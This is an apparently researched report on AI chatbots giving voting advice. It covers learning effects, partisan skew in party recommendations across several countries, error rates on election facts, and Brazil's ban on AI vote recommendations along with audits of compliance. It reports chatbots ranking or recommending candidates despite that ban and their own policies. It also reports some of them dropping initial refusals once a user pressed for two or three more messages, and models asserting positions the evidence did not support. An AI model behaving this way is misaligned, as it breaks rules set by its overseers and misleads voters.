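Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using something outside the head, such as a notebook or a phone, to reduce the mental work of a task. In VCU News' *Here are five primary dangers from political AI chatbots*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that voters who rely on AI summaries may lose the habit of critical evaluation. He presents this as a long-term concern and does not base it on a study of voters.

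The existing studies mostly measured memory and learning. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save their notes remembered less of the trivia than those who thought it would erase them. Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes newer research in which people who searched the web themselves gained deeper knowledge than people who read chatbot summaries. This finding seems to conflict with the political trials, but those mostly tested whether people could recognise a true statement, which is easier than explaining a subject.

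An experiment in Turkish high schools comes closer to testing the critics' claim, because it measured a skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

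Applying the 17% figure to voters would be a mistake. The students would otherwise have solved the problems themselves, so the chatbot took away practice. Voters who normally study their ballots would also lose practice, but those who would have guessed or skipped a race would not. Mathematics also reuses the same methods, while a decision about rent control depends partly on a person's values. Nobody has shown that chatbot use similarly weakens people's ability to apply their values.

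Still, the Turkish result shows that a chatbot can improve someone's work while leaving her less able to do it alone, so better answers don't prove that people are learning. BallotBot's users showed the improvement without the loss, but they used it for only one session, which is too short for a habit to disappear.

### Designs that make the user think first

If the danger is getting an answer too early, a chatbot could make the user do some of the work before it gives one. Voting advice applications already do this in a small way, since users must take a position on each statement before they see a match. The experiment by Germann and colleagues can't show whether this step helps, because both groups answered the questions and only the results differed.

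Semra Sevi, a political scientist in Toronto, and her colleagues built a chatbot that starts from the user's priorities and explains where the parties stand on them, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who supported no party (Macdonald, 2026). Users' knowledge of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions barely changed. The gain may be larger on the issues users cared about only because they discussed those with the chatbot, but those are also the issues on which they would want to compare parties.

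Chatbots don't always lead people to seek more information. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) compared a chatbot version of a voting advice application with an enhanced questionnaire during the 2024 European elections. Among the 159 participants, those who used the questionnaire asked for extra information more often.

Users may also answer a chatbot's questions without thinking about them. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a fact-checking chatbot that asks users to examine a picture and give their reasons before it helps them judge a claim. One American was checking a claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania. When the chatbot asked what was in the picture, which showed a parade in Ohio four years earlier, the participant replied that it was a good topic. Users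 who had such conversations did not always learn how to check claims for themselves. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) similarly concludes that a user's engagement and confidence in dealing with politics matter more than how the model explains things.

Other designs present people with views they don't expect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had partisans discuss issues with chatbots that either confirmed or contradicted their expectations, but it mainly measured polarization, and a person can become less hostile without reasoning any better. For party primaries, where candidates often agree on policy, *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes giving voters profiles of the candidates to read, without matching voters to a candidate.

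No trial of voting advice seems to have compared people who get a chatbot's recommendation immediately with people who must first rank their priorities and answer a counterargument. The extra steps might help people reason better, or might lead them to give up and ask a different chatbot. Researchers running such a trial would have to count the people who quit, because a design that works only for those who finish could leave everyone else with less help.

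### The evidence that is missing

The largest gap is the lack of long-term studies. Velez and colleagues followed more than 3,000 people for three months, but everyone in their trial used a chatbot, and the main outcome was opinion about a basic income. Users' trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks. Higher trust could make people check its answers less over time, though the researchers didn't test this.

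*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), a registered trial in Benin, includes a group that gets no chatbot. Researchers recruited students around the April 2026 presidential election, aiming for about 3,000, and paid for some of them to use a chatbot through WhatsApp until mid-May. They will measure the students' political knowledge and whether they voted. The trial runs until June 2027 and will provide more evidence about the effects of access to information than about the effects of repeatedly asking for political judgments.

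People who ask for verdicts at every election are hard to study because such requests are still rare, as Anthropic's conversation data showed. A trial could recruit people willing to ask, then give some of them recommendations and others only information through at least two elections. Before the second one, the researchers would take the chatbot away and ask everyone to decide on an unfamiliar ballot measure and answer an objection to their choice.

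A study would need a large sample to detect an effect on turnout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72%, it would need about 8,000 people in each group, and official voting records would be a better measure than asking participants whether they voted. A study of reasoning could be much smaller, but researchers would first have to agree on a standard for good political reasoning that doesn't reward particular conclusions.

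## How accurate and fair chatbot voting help is

A chatbot can advise a voter badly by recommending a party that suits her less well than another. It can also treat parties unfairly by recommending the same one to too many voters. Researchers test for both faults by giving a model the views of many real or invented voters and asking it to choose a party for each. A chatbot that gives only political information avoids these faults, but its accuracy still needs testing because it may get facts wrong, such as a registration deadline.

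### Gemini's advice to German voters

Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the positions and priorities of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and asked it to name one party for each person. They then used the matching formula to compare that party with the one the person had voted for.

For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party for just over a third, and a more distant one for about 12%. On average, following the advice would have brought a voter about 1.5 points closer to her party on an issue of the highest importance, measured on an 11-point scale. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

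Comparing the advice with actual votes makes Gemini look better than it is, because people vote for reasons that three questions can't capture. A voter who chose the Social Democrats (SPD) for their pension policy counts as having made a mistake if the Greens are closer to her on climate. Atkinson and Saproza therefore also compared Gemini with a rule that always picks the nearest party, using positions that country experts had assigned. Gemini agreed with the rule for just under 70% of voters. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because the researchers measured distance with the same expert positions that the rule uses, which makes the rule right by definition.

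Gemini did worse on fairness. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the rule recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with the rule's 5%, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a newer party that combines left-wing economics with a tougher line on immigration. When Gemini picked the wrong party, it usually picked one on the voter's side of politics. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the rule matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and most of the voters whose Die Linke match Gemini missed were matched with the SPD instead.

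Even a slight bias can hurt small parties. In 2025 the BSW fell about 10,000 votes short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament, or roughly one vote in 5,000. A popular chatbot that almost never named the party could have caused that shortfall by itself, even if very few people followed its advice.

The researchers ran the whole test a second time to see how much the results depended on chance. Gemini named the same party both times for 85% of voters, so about 900 people would have got different advice if they had asked again. The totals for each party barely changed, so chance in a single run does not explain the tilt towards the AfD.

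The test still differs a good deal from a real conversation. Gemini received the voters in files of 20 and had to name one party for each without comment, so it could not indicate when two parties suited a voter almost equally well. The test also covered only three issues, far fewer than the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat. Nobody has repeated it with ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why a few parties get most of the recommendations

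Tests in three other countries also found that chatbots favour a few parties. The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with the voting advice applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election. In February and March 2026, the University of Copenhagen researchers who measured chatbots' own political positions also asked the chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki did the same in the last week of Japan's snap election in early 2026, as Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*.

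| Test | Voters | Recommended unusually often | Recommended rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Atkinson and Saproza | 6,022 survey respondents | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |
| Netherlands, data protection authority | Test profiles | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | CDA and several others |
| Denmark, University of Copenhagen | Fictitious voters built from candidates' answers | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
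| Japan, Free Systems | 36,300 invented profiles | Communist Party, for left-leaning voters | Other left-leaning parties with similar positions |

In the Dutch test, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. They almost never named the Christian Democratic CDA, even for profiles that matched its positions exactly. In Denmark, some models never ranked Venstre, one of the country's largest parties, first. That is hard to defend, because the researchers built the voter profiles from the answers of real candidates, presumably including Venstre's.

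In the Japanese test, the chatbots' recommendations depended far more on voters' policy positions than on their sex or region. Changing a profile's position on a single issue, such as defence spending, moved the share of recommendations for a party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Changing the voter's sex or region moved it by 0.5 to 7 points. Yet all the models overwhelmingly recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though it holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house and at least three other parties took broadly similar positions on the issues tested. Hall found the same pattern when he repeated the basic experiment with newer models.

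A chatbot's small preference for one party can produce a large imbalance in its recommendations when several parties fit a voter about equally well. Suppose 900 voters are all 10 points away from one left-wing party and 11 points away from two others. A voting advice application would show each voter that the three parties are nearly tied. If a chatbot is asked for a single name and always picks the party it has the most information about, that party gets all 900 recommendations. Each voter loses little, because the parties suit her almost equally, but the other two parties get no recommendations.

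Which party a model has the best information about probably depends on what has been written about each party and who can read it. Japan's Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper that anyone can read online, while the large commercial newspapers increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When Hall and Miyazaki asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified the major newspapers and broadcasters correctly every time but often labelled the party's site as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible, but Hall and Miyazaki didn't test it by removing the site and asking the models again.

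Publicity may explain some of the other results. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had come first and second in the previous Dutch election, so older training text would have contained a lot about them. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD gets so much attention from journalists and scholars that it appears in training text more often than its smaller rivals. The Danish researchers offer no specific cause, but they point out that most models are trained mainly on English-language and often American text, so nobody knows how much they have learned about Danish parties.

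Questionnaires mostly place the models left of centre, but these political leanings predict the results poorly. The party that gained most in Germany was on the far right, and the three that gained in Denmark come from the left, the centre and the right. A company could therefore make its model answer a questionnaire more neutrally and still leave its recommendations just as uneven.

The tests also can't be ranked by how biased the chatbots were, because they used different models and different kinds of voters. The models in the Danish test relied on what they had learned in training, while those in the Japanese test drew on websites. Candidates' answers are more consistent than ordinary voters' answers. In a country with many similar parties, a chatbot more often has to choose between parties that match a voter almost equally well, so the same model may look fairer in a two-party system.

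### Why nobody can trace the advice

Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, a chatbot has no published rule to check. Atkinson and Saproza had 6,022 recommendations, the full prompt and the expert positions, and still could not find out why Gemini favoured the AfD. They say its training data may have included more about the AfD, or the model may have placed the Christian Democrats closer to the centre on immigration than the experts did, weighted the issues in its own way, or used a different definition of a good match.

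A numerical example illustrates the last possibility. Political scientists have proposed a "directional" rule, under which voters prefer a party that takes their side strongly to one that is merely close to their position. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 11, with a midpoint of 6, a voter who wants somewhat tighter immigration rules is at 8, one party is also at 8, and another is at 11. The distance rule picks the party at 8. The directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the party at 8 and 2 × 5 = 10 for the party at 11, so it picks the more extreme party.

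If Gemini worked this way, it would send moderately conservative voters to the AfD, which it did, but it would also send moderately left-wing voters to Die Linke, and it did the reverse. Greater familiarity would explain why the SPD gained at Die Linke's expense, but it doesn't as easily explain why the AfD gained at the expense of the Christian Democrats, who are at least as well known. No single explanation fits all the results, and the model may have worked differently for different voters.

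A chatbot's stated reasons for recommending a party may not be the real ones, so researchers have to change one detail about the voter at a time, as Hall and Miyazaki did with issues, sex and region. This shows which details affect the recommendation, but not why the chatbot picks one of four similar parties over the others. To test whether a model is reacting to a party's name or to its policies, researchers can also hide the parties' names and see whether the recommendation changes.

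An individual voter can't run such experiments, which need thousands of conversations. But she can ask the chatbot for the two or three closest parties instead of one, ask where each disagrees with her, and check those points against the parties' programmes. That gives her most of the benefit of a published rule, but it takes some of the time she wanted to save.

### How often chatbots get election facts wrong

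Chatbots used to be very unreliable about elections. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), experts tested five leading models before the American presidential election. According to PBS, the experts judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Meta's Llama 2 told users that Californians could vote by text message through a service that doesn't exist.

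Later tests give very different figures, partly because they count different things as errors. The low figures in the table come from States United, which asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries routine questions in a few states. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that put popular search queries to seven AI services. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that used an address in every American county to test six chatbots. Forum AI's figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

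| Test | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Answers with a factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| The same, January and February 2026 | Answers with a factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Answers about how to vote that were wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
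| The same | Answers about how to vote that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Wrong congressional district, among guides that named one | 22% |

The 0% is less impressive than it looks because States United counted an answer as accurate if everything in it was true, even if it left out something important. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. A voter who gets four of nine names has been told nothing false, but she may never hear of the candidate she would have liked best. A test that counts omissions will find many more faults. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports one such test, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

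Accuracy also varies by chatbot. In Gardner's October sample, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, which lets programmers connect directly to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, the nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. It hasn't published that comparison in detail, so the error rate for Claude's ordinary users may have been somewhat lower than one in three.

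The Post's voter guides show that chatbots still have difficulty working out what is on a person's ballot. About 41% of the guides named the right congressional district for the address, about 11% named the wrong one, and 48% didn't name one. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. Claude presented a candidate for Wyoming state treasurer and one for schools superintendent as opponents for the US Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged by then to get official voting data from Democracy Works, so having good data available doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

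Some errors came from websites that appear to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a site whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He corrected the page, but users would have had little reason to doubt a confidently worded answer with a link below it.

The information-only rule removes the risk of slanted recommendations but leaves factual errors, which can do a voter more harm. A voter who follows Gemini to her second-best party still votes for something close to what she wants, whereas one who misses the registration deadline because a chatbot got it wrong doesn't vote at all. Such errors are easier to manage, because an election office can confirm a date but not whether a party was the right choice. Chatbots could direct voters to official sources more often than they do. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned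 the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, though it did so in 88.2% of those about polling places.

These studies also don't compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise have used. Search engines return outdated pages, and friends misremember dates. Luettgau and colleagues made that comparison in their British trial, but only for policy issues, not for deadlines or ballots. An error rate of 13.9% is too high for questions about how to vote, but nobody knows whether voters' other sources are more accurate.

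Voters also don't necessarily get the information-only service that companies describe. NPR posed as three invented New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots about state races. All five declined to recommend anyone at first. After two or three more messages, some saying the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates. None gave a list to the independent, who was worried about the cost of living, so only the voters whose views already pointed to a party got names. The test was small, and NPR doesn't seem to have measured how well the listed candidates matched the voters' views.

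### What models do when the evidence is poor

A chatbot can misreport a party's position because it found the wrong text or misread the right one. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested for misreading separately by giving models the text. They rewrote 485 statements of party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer in a standard form and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where each party stood. Other AI models then checked whether the answers were accurate, free of slant, and as certain as the evidence warranted.

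For Germany, the models passed an average of 97% of the checks when given a clear passage. Surrounding it with irrelevant passages made almost no difference. The average fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague, and 80% when they added a second passage that contradicted it.

The models failed in different ways. When given no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually said the evidence was missing but then often answered from memory. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. The researchers count answering from memory as a failure. That seems a little too strict in Claude's case, since a voter who hears "I have no source for this, but the party has probably opposed it" is better off than one who hears nothing. Answers from memory are much less likely to be right for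 a council candidate than for a national party.

Vague passages caused a more serious problem. The researchers wrote them to sound like evasive politicians, for example by calling an issue a top priority without saying what the party would do about it. The models flagged the evidence as unclear in only 61% of cases, and in about a quarter they added claims that the passage didn't support. Given two contradictory passages about a German party, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often simply adopted the position in the first. A voter would get a definite position that the party may never have taken.

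The models rarely praised or criticised the parties, but they toned down the parties' language. In the German test, this affected the AfD most, and hiding the party's name reduced the effect. A voter could end up thinking a radical party is more moderate than it is. This finding is less certain than the others, because the AI judges disagreed most about it and the standardised passages used stronger language than the originals. No humans checked the judges' scores.

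These results are encouraging overall for the information-only rule, since they suggest that models report party positions well when they have a clear and reliable text. Peters and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which working systems departed from parties' official positions in 25% to 54% of cases, so finding the right text is probably much of the problem. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial in California and Texas of a neutral chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. It reports that the chatbot's users chose candidates who matched their policy preferences better than people who used whatever source they preferred did. Good information may therefore produce some of the benefit that Atkinson and Saproza hoped to get from recommendations.

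A clear description of a candidate can still be unreliable. Hall complains that when a congressional candidate in Florida says he cares about affordability, the model repeats the claim without checking his voting record or donors. The report is accurate but tells the voter little, and it rewards campaigns that fill the web with pleasant promises. A model could check the record and still let the voter judge it.

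### Local races and smaller languages

If models do worst when evidence is missing or contradictory, they should make more mistakes about local elections, which get less coverage. The available evidence mostly supports this. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies before the 2026 election and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions. The services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates, and said that voters needed identification at polling stations when they didn't. In the Post's results, chatbots also failed when they had to go from a state to a particular address.

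But no study has asked the same chatbots the same questions about national and local races, and a prominent race whose candidates are still changing can be harder for a chatbot than an obscure one with two candidates. In the States United study, ChatGPT's lists were incomplete for 88.9% of questions about governors but for only 28.6% of questions about secretaries of state, a less prominent office. Most of the gaps were in Arizona, where at least nine people were running for governor and more could still join. None of these American tests measured whether a chatbot's advice suited the voter in races for judge and school board, where voters most want help.

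The evidence on how accuracy varies by language comes mainly from Spanish. In tests before the 2024 election, more than half of the models' Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of their English answers (Fortune, 2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* found the gap was widest for Mixtral, Llama and Claude, while GPT-4 and Gemini were about equally accurate in both languages.

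ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of 2,400 answers from six models about ten states, found that the models still did worse in Spanish than in English. ISD suggests that they have fewer Spanish sources to draw on. In Gardner's study, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish, so someone who doesn't read English well usually could not have used them to check the answer.

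Chatbots don't always do worse in languages with fewer speakers. In the test by Peters and colleagues, the models scored higher on Dutch parties than on German ones, although far more people speak German. The two countries' parties and questions differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the models had little difficulty with Dutch once they were given the right passage. The number of speakers probably matters less than whether someone has published clear, current election information in the language.

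## Brazil's ban on AI voting recommendations, and the alternatives

Brazil has written a version of the information-only rule into law, and it is stricter than the rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their own models. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and issues many of the regulations that govern them. In January 2026 its president, Cármen Lúcia, warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report. On 2 March the court's seven judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), a set of campaign rules that includes a ban on voting recommendations by AI.

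### What the rule forbids

Article 28, paragraph 1-C, bars companies that offer AI systems online from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns or parties. They also may not give electoral opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. These bans apply even if the user asks.

The ban therefore covers conditional advice as well as a model's own opinions. A voter in Salvador who cares most about crime can ask a chatbot what each candidate for governor proposes to do about it, but the chatbot may not tell her which candidate suits her best. Anthropic would have broken the rule if Robert Siebelink had been voting in Brazil when Claude gave him the help it gave him in California.

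The resolution doesn't define ranking, so it could restrict even plain political information. Any list of candidates puts someone first. If a user asks who is ahead in the polls, an accurate answer puts the candidates in order, as newspapers do every week of a campaign, but a literal reading of the rule forbids a chatbot from doing so.

The problem is worst in elections for the lower house of Congress. Each state elects its federal deputies from a single statewide pool, and in 2022 voters in São Paulo had more than a thousand candidates to choose from. A chatbot can't usefully describe a thousand people in one answer, so it has to pick some, which looks a lot like prioritising them. Voting is also compulsory for most Brazilian adults, so those who find the list overwhelming can cast a blank vote but can't simply stay at home. These are the races in which they would gain most from help.

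### The court's reason

Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wrote that the ban was meant to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how voters decide. In the same opinion, he praised campaigning in the "real world" because algorithms can't manipulate it. The new rules make some of this campaigning easier, for example by expressly allowing leafleting in squares and street markets.

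Brazilian law already makes distinctions of this kind. A newspaper may endorse a candidate, while radio and television stations may not give any candidate privileged treatment during the campaign. The resolution in effect treats chatbots like broadcasters. That is reasonable if the concern is audience size, since one popular model can reach more voters than any newspaper. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, gave AFP another reason. He expects voters to assume that chatbots are neutral and so to read their answers less critically. Some politicians encourage this. Flávio Bolsonaro, the main right-wing candidate for president, told his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". X's chatbot, Grok, had recently authenticated a fake photograph of him with a banker under investigation and supplied a date for the meeting.

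But "interference" describes some recommendations much better than others. It fits when a model promotes the candidate it favours. It fits less well when a voter states her priorities and asks for the closest match, because she requested the recommendation and can ignore it. A one-sided summary full of facts may interfere more than an open recommendation, judging by the persuasion experiments. The resolution's ban on indirect favouring could cover such a summary, but the favouring would be far harder to prove in court.

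The judges received 326 contributions on the campaign rules before they voted, according to Nunes Marques. Some of the results pleased civil society groups. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, notes that several groups had proposed another change, which bars campaigns from using contests and prizes to pay people to post political content.

### Compliance plans

Article 125-B requires internet companies to file a compliance plan. For each relevant article, including article 28, the plan must state what the company will do, how it will measure progress, and when it expects results. The details depend on a separate order from the court's president.

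This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes every few months, because the company has to propose a measurable target and can then be held to it. But some companies have less incentive than others to file a good plan. The resolution makes the plan a condition for two registrations, both connected with the paid promotion of campaign content. A social network that sells such promotion has a reason to comply. OpenAI bans political advertising in ChatGPT, so it loses nothing if it can't register.

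### What the audits found

The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has repeatedly tested seven chatbots during the election year for *Boca de IA* (2026). The first round began in March, just before the court published its resolution, and the second followed in May. The researchers opened a new free account with each service and put every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier exchanges couldn't influence the answer. They asked 12 questions: who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president and for governor in five states, who would be best on crime, health and the economy, and whether Brazil's electronic voting machines were reliable.

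Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports on the fourth round, from early July, which extended the question about governors to all 26 states and the federal district.

| Chatbot | Answers with ranking, March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
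| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Across the first two rounds, the apparent rise in chatbots ranking candidates after the court's ban came entirely from Meta AI. In March it refused all political questions. Meta replaced the model behind it in April, and by May it was ranking candidates in every answer. For the other six chatbots, the average share of answers that ranked candidates fell slightly, from 77% to 74%.

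The changes for individual chatbots rest on very few answers. The May percentages are consistent with 11 scored questions per tool, presumably all except the one about voting machines. If so, Claude's rise from 17% to 55% represents about four more answers, and DeepSeek's fall from 73% to 36% represents four fewer. Chatbots' answers vary between attempts, so ITS Rio might have got noticeably different figures if it had asked again the next day.

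The July figures are more reliable, since they are consistent with 33 scored questions per tool, but they aren't directly comparable with May's. Chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of answers about governors and 81% of answers about the presidency, and the July round contained far more questions about governors. With May's mix of questions, the July average would have been about 86%. That is still higher than May's 78%, so there may have been a real increase.

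### How much of the ranking was advice

ITS Rio defined ranking broadly in its audit. Because no court had yet interpreted the ban, it treated any ordering of candidates as a violation, even one based on their standing in the polls. By July, the definition also covered answers that highlighted one candidate or mentioned only a few with no reason for leaving out the rest.

Some of the answers clearly break the rule. When asked in May who would be best on crime, Grok gave a "practical recommendation", saying that Ronaldo Caiado had the best record of reducing violence and that Flávio Bolsonaro would suit people who wanted tougher national policies. When asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name, partly because a betting market gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. The question was who would govern best, and a candidate's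 odds of winning don't measure that. Brazil had also banned betting contracts on elections the month before.

Claude's answers are harder to judge. In July, it began every answer about the best candidate by declining to give an opinion, then gave an overview that listed the candidates in some order. The researchers conclude that the text after the refusal can still create a hierarchy. They are right, but a voter who asks for the best candidate and gets a description of each one has received political information. Because the 90% figure counts such answers together with Grok's recommendation, it is a poor measure of how often chatbots told Brazilians whom to choose.

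The broad definition covers the harm a chatbot does to candidates by leaving them out every time, which a count of endorsements would miss. In May, few of the chatbots mentioned minor candidates such as Samara Martins, Hertz Dias and Rui Costa Pimenta.

DeepSeek's May answers show that a chatbot can comply. It often declined to recommend anyone and sent the user to the parties or the electoral courts' websites. Such answers are safe for the company but give the voter almost no help, and they would probably become common if the court strictly enforced the broad reading.

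Between March and May, the share of the chatbots' answers that pointed to official sources rose from 12% to 30%. The factual error rate stayed at 4%, though the worst errors disappeared, such as Perplexity's denial in March that there would be a presidential election in 2026. In July the error rate was higher for governors than for the presidency, and highest in the North and Northeast, two of the country's poorer regions.

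### Lula before Bolsonaro

Results from other tests varied with how the researchers asked and what they counted. In April, AFP asked three chatbots to name the best candidates, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT's "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas, who had ruled out running for president, and Romeu Zema. President Lula ranked between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or didn't appear.

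Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reported for the newspaper Correio Braziliense that the campaign group Eko found in August that chatbots gave misinformation and personalised answers to the user. The newspaper ran its own test and found that the platforms behaved differently from one another. Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, describes a larger study, published in September, which found that chatbots suggest candidates. It covered 18,360 answers in 1,679 conversations with chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. That is about 11 answers per conversation, whereas ITS Rio asked each question once without following up. Longer conversations matter because many chatbots refuse at first but comply later.

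Two days before the first round of voting, a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research centre, reported more reassuring results. The chatbots avoided telling people how to vote. But when an answer mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, it named Lula first 98.7% of the time, according to *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Caparroz, 2026). The article adds that this isn't a sign of political preference.

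A model could list Lula first for innocent reasons. He was the sitting president and led in many polls, including one in August that had him ahead by 39% to 30%. A model that lists candidates by office or poll standing will nearly always start with him, whatever it has learned about his policies. Alphabetical order can't be the explanation, because Flávio comes before both Lula and Luiz.

Even if the order of names in a chatbot's answer has a harmless cause, it could still influence voters. The best evidence on name order comes from ballot papers. California has long used a lottery to decide the order of names, and the political scientists Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used it to study elections from 1978 to 2002. They found that being listed first gave major-party candidates no detectable benefit in general elections, but gained them one to three percentage points in primaries. In nonpartisan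 races, candidates gained about three points. Nearly every Brazilian voter already had an opinion of Lula and of the Bolsonaro family, so the order of their names in a chatbot's answer probably made very little difference. The order could matter more in a race for deputy, where most of the names are unfamiliar.

This is also easy to fix by having the chatbot name all the registered candidates in a new random order each time. Someone would still come first in every answer, but no candidate would benefit overall. The court could check this without deciding what counts as favouritism. In 1,000 answers that name both leading candidates, each should appear before the other about 500 times, and a result outside 470 to 530 would suggest that the shuffling wasn't working. The compliance plans are supposed to contain measurable indicators of this kind.

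### Enforcement before the October vote

The resolution sets no specific penalty for a chatbot that recommends a candidate. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but the amounts aren't fixed in advance and a company could contest them. When AFP showed that the chatbots were still ranking candidates, OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and continues to refine its models. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. That reply doesn't address the rule, which applies even when the user asks for a recommendation.

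Federal prosecutors added ITS Rio's May report to one of their case files. On 2 September, the court's unit for countering disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026). The newsletter argues that this assessment was too generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots. The chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right, but they cast doubt on the country's voting machines, and certain prompts could get them to choose a candidate.

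Within a month, one body reported that chatbots broke the rule in 90% of answers, and the court's unit reported that they behaved extremely responsibly. Both could be true of the same answers if the unit was looking for explicit endorsements. Companies can't be expected to comply with a rule when the people who apply it disagree this much about what it means. The court was also unlikely to punish anyone before the vote, because its own unit was satisfied.

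On 7 August the court did set up an advisory council on disinformation and the misuse of AI. Crítica's *TSE cria conselho para monitorar desinformação e IA nas eleições* (2026) reports that the council would meet monthly until the end of December and that the court hadn't yet chosen its members. That left time for perhaps two meetings before the first round.

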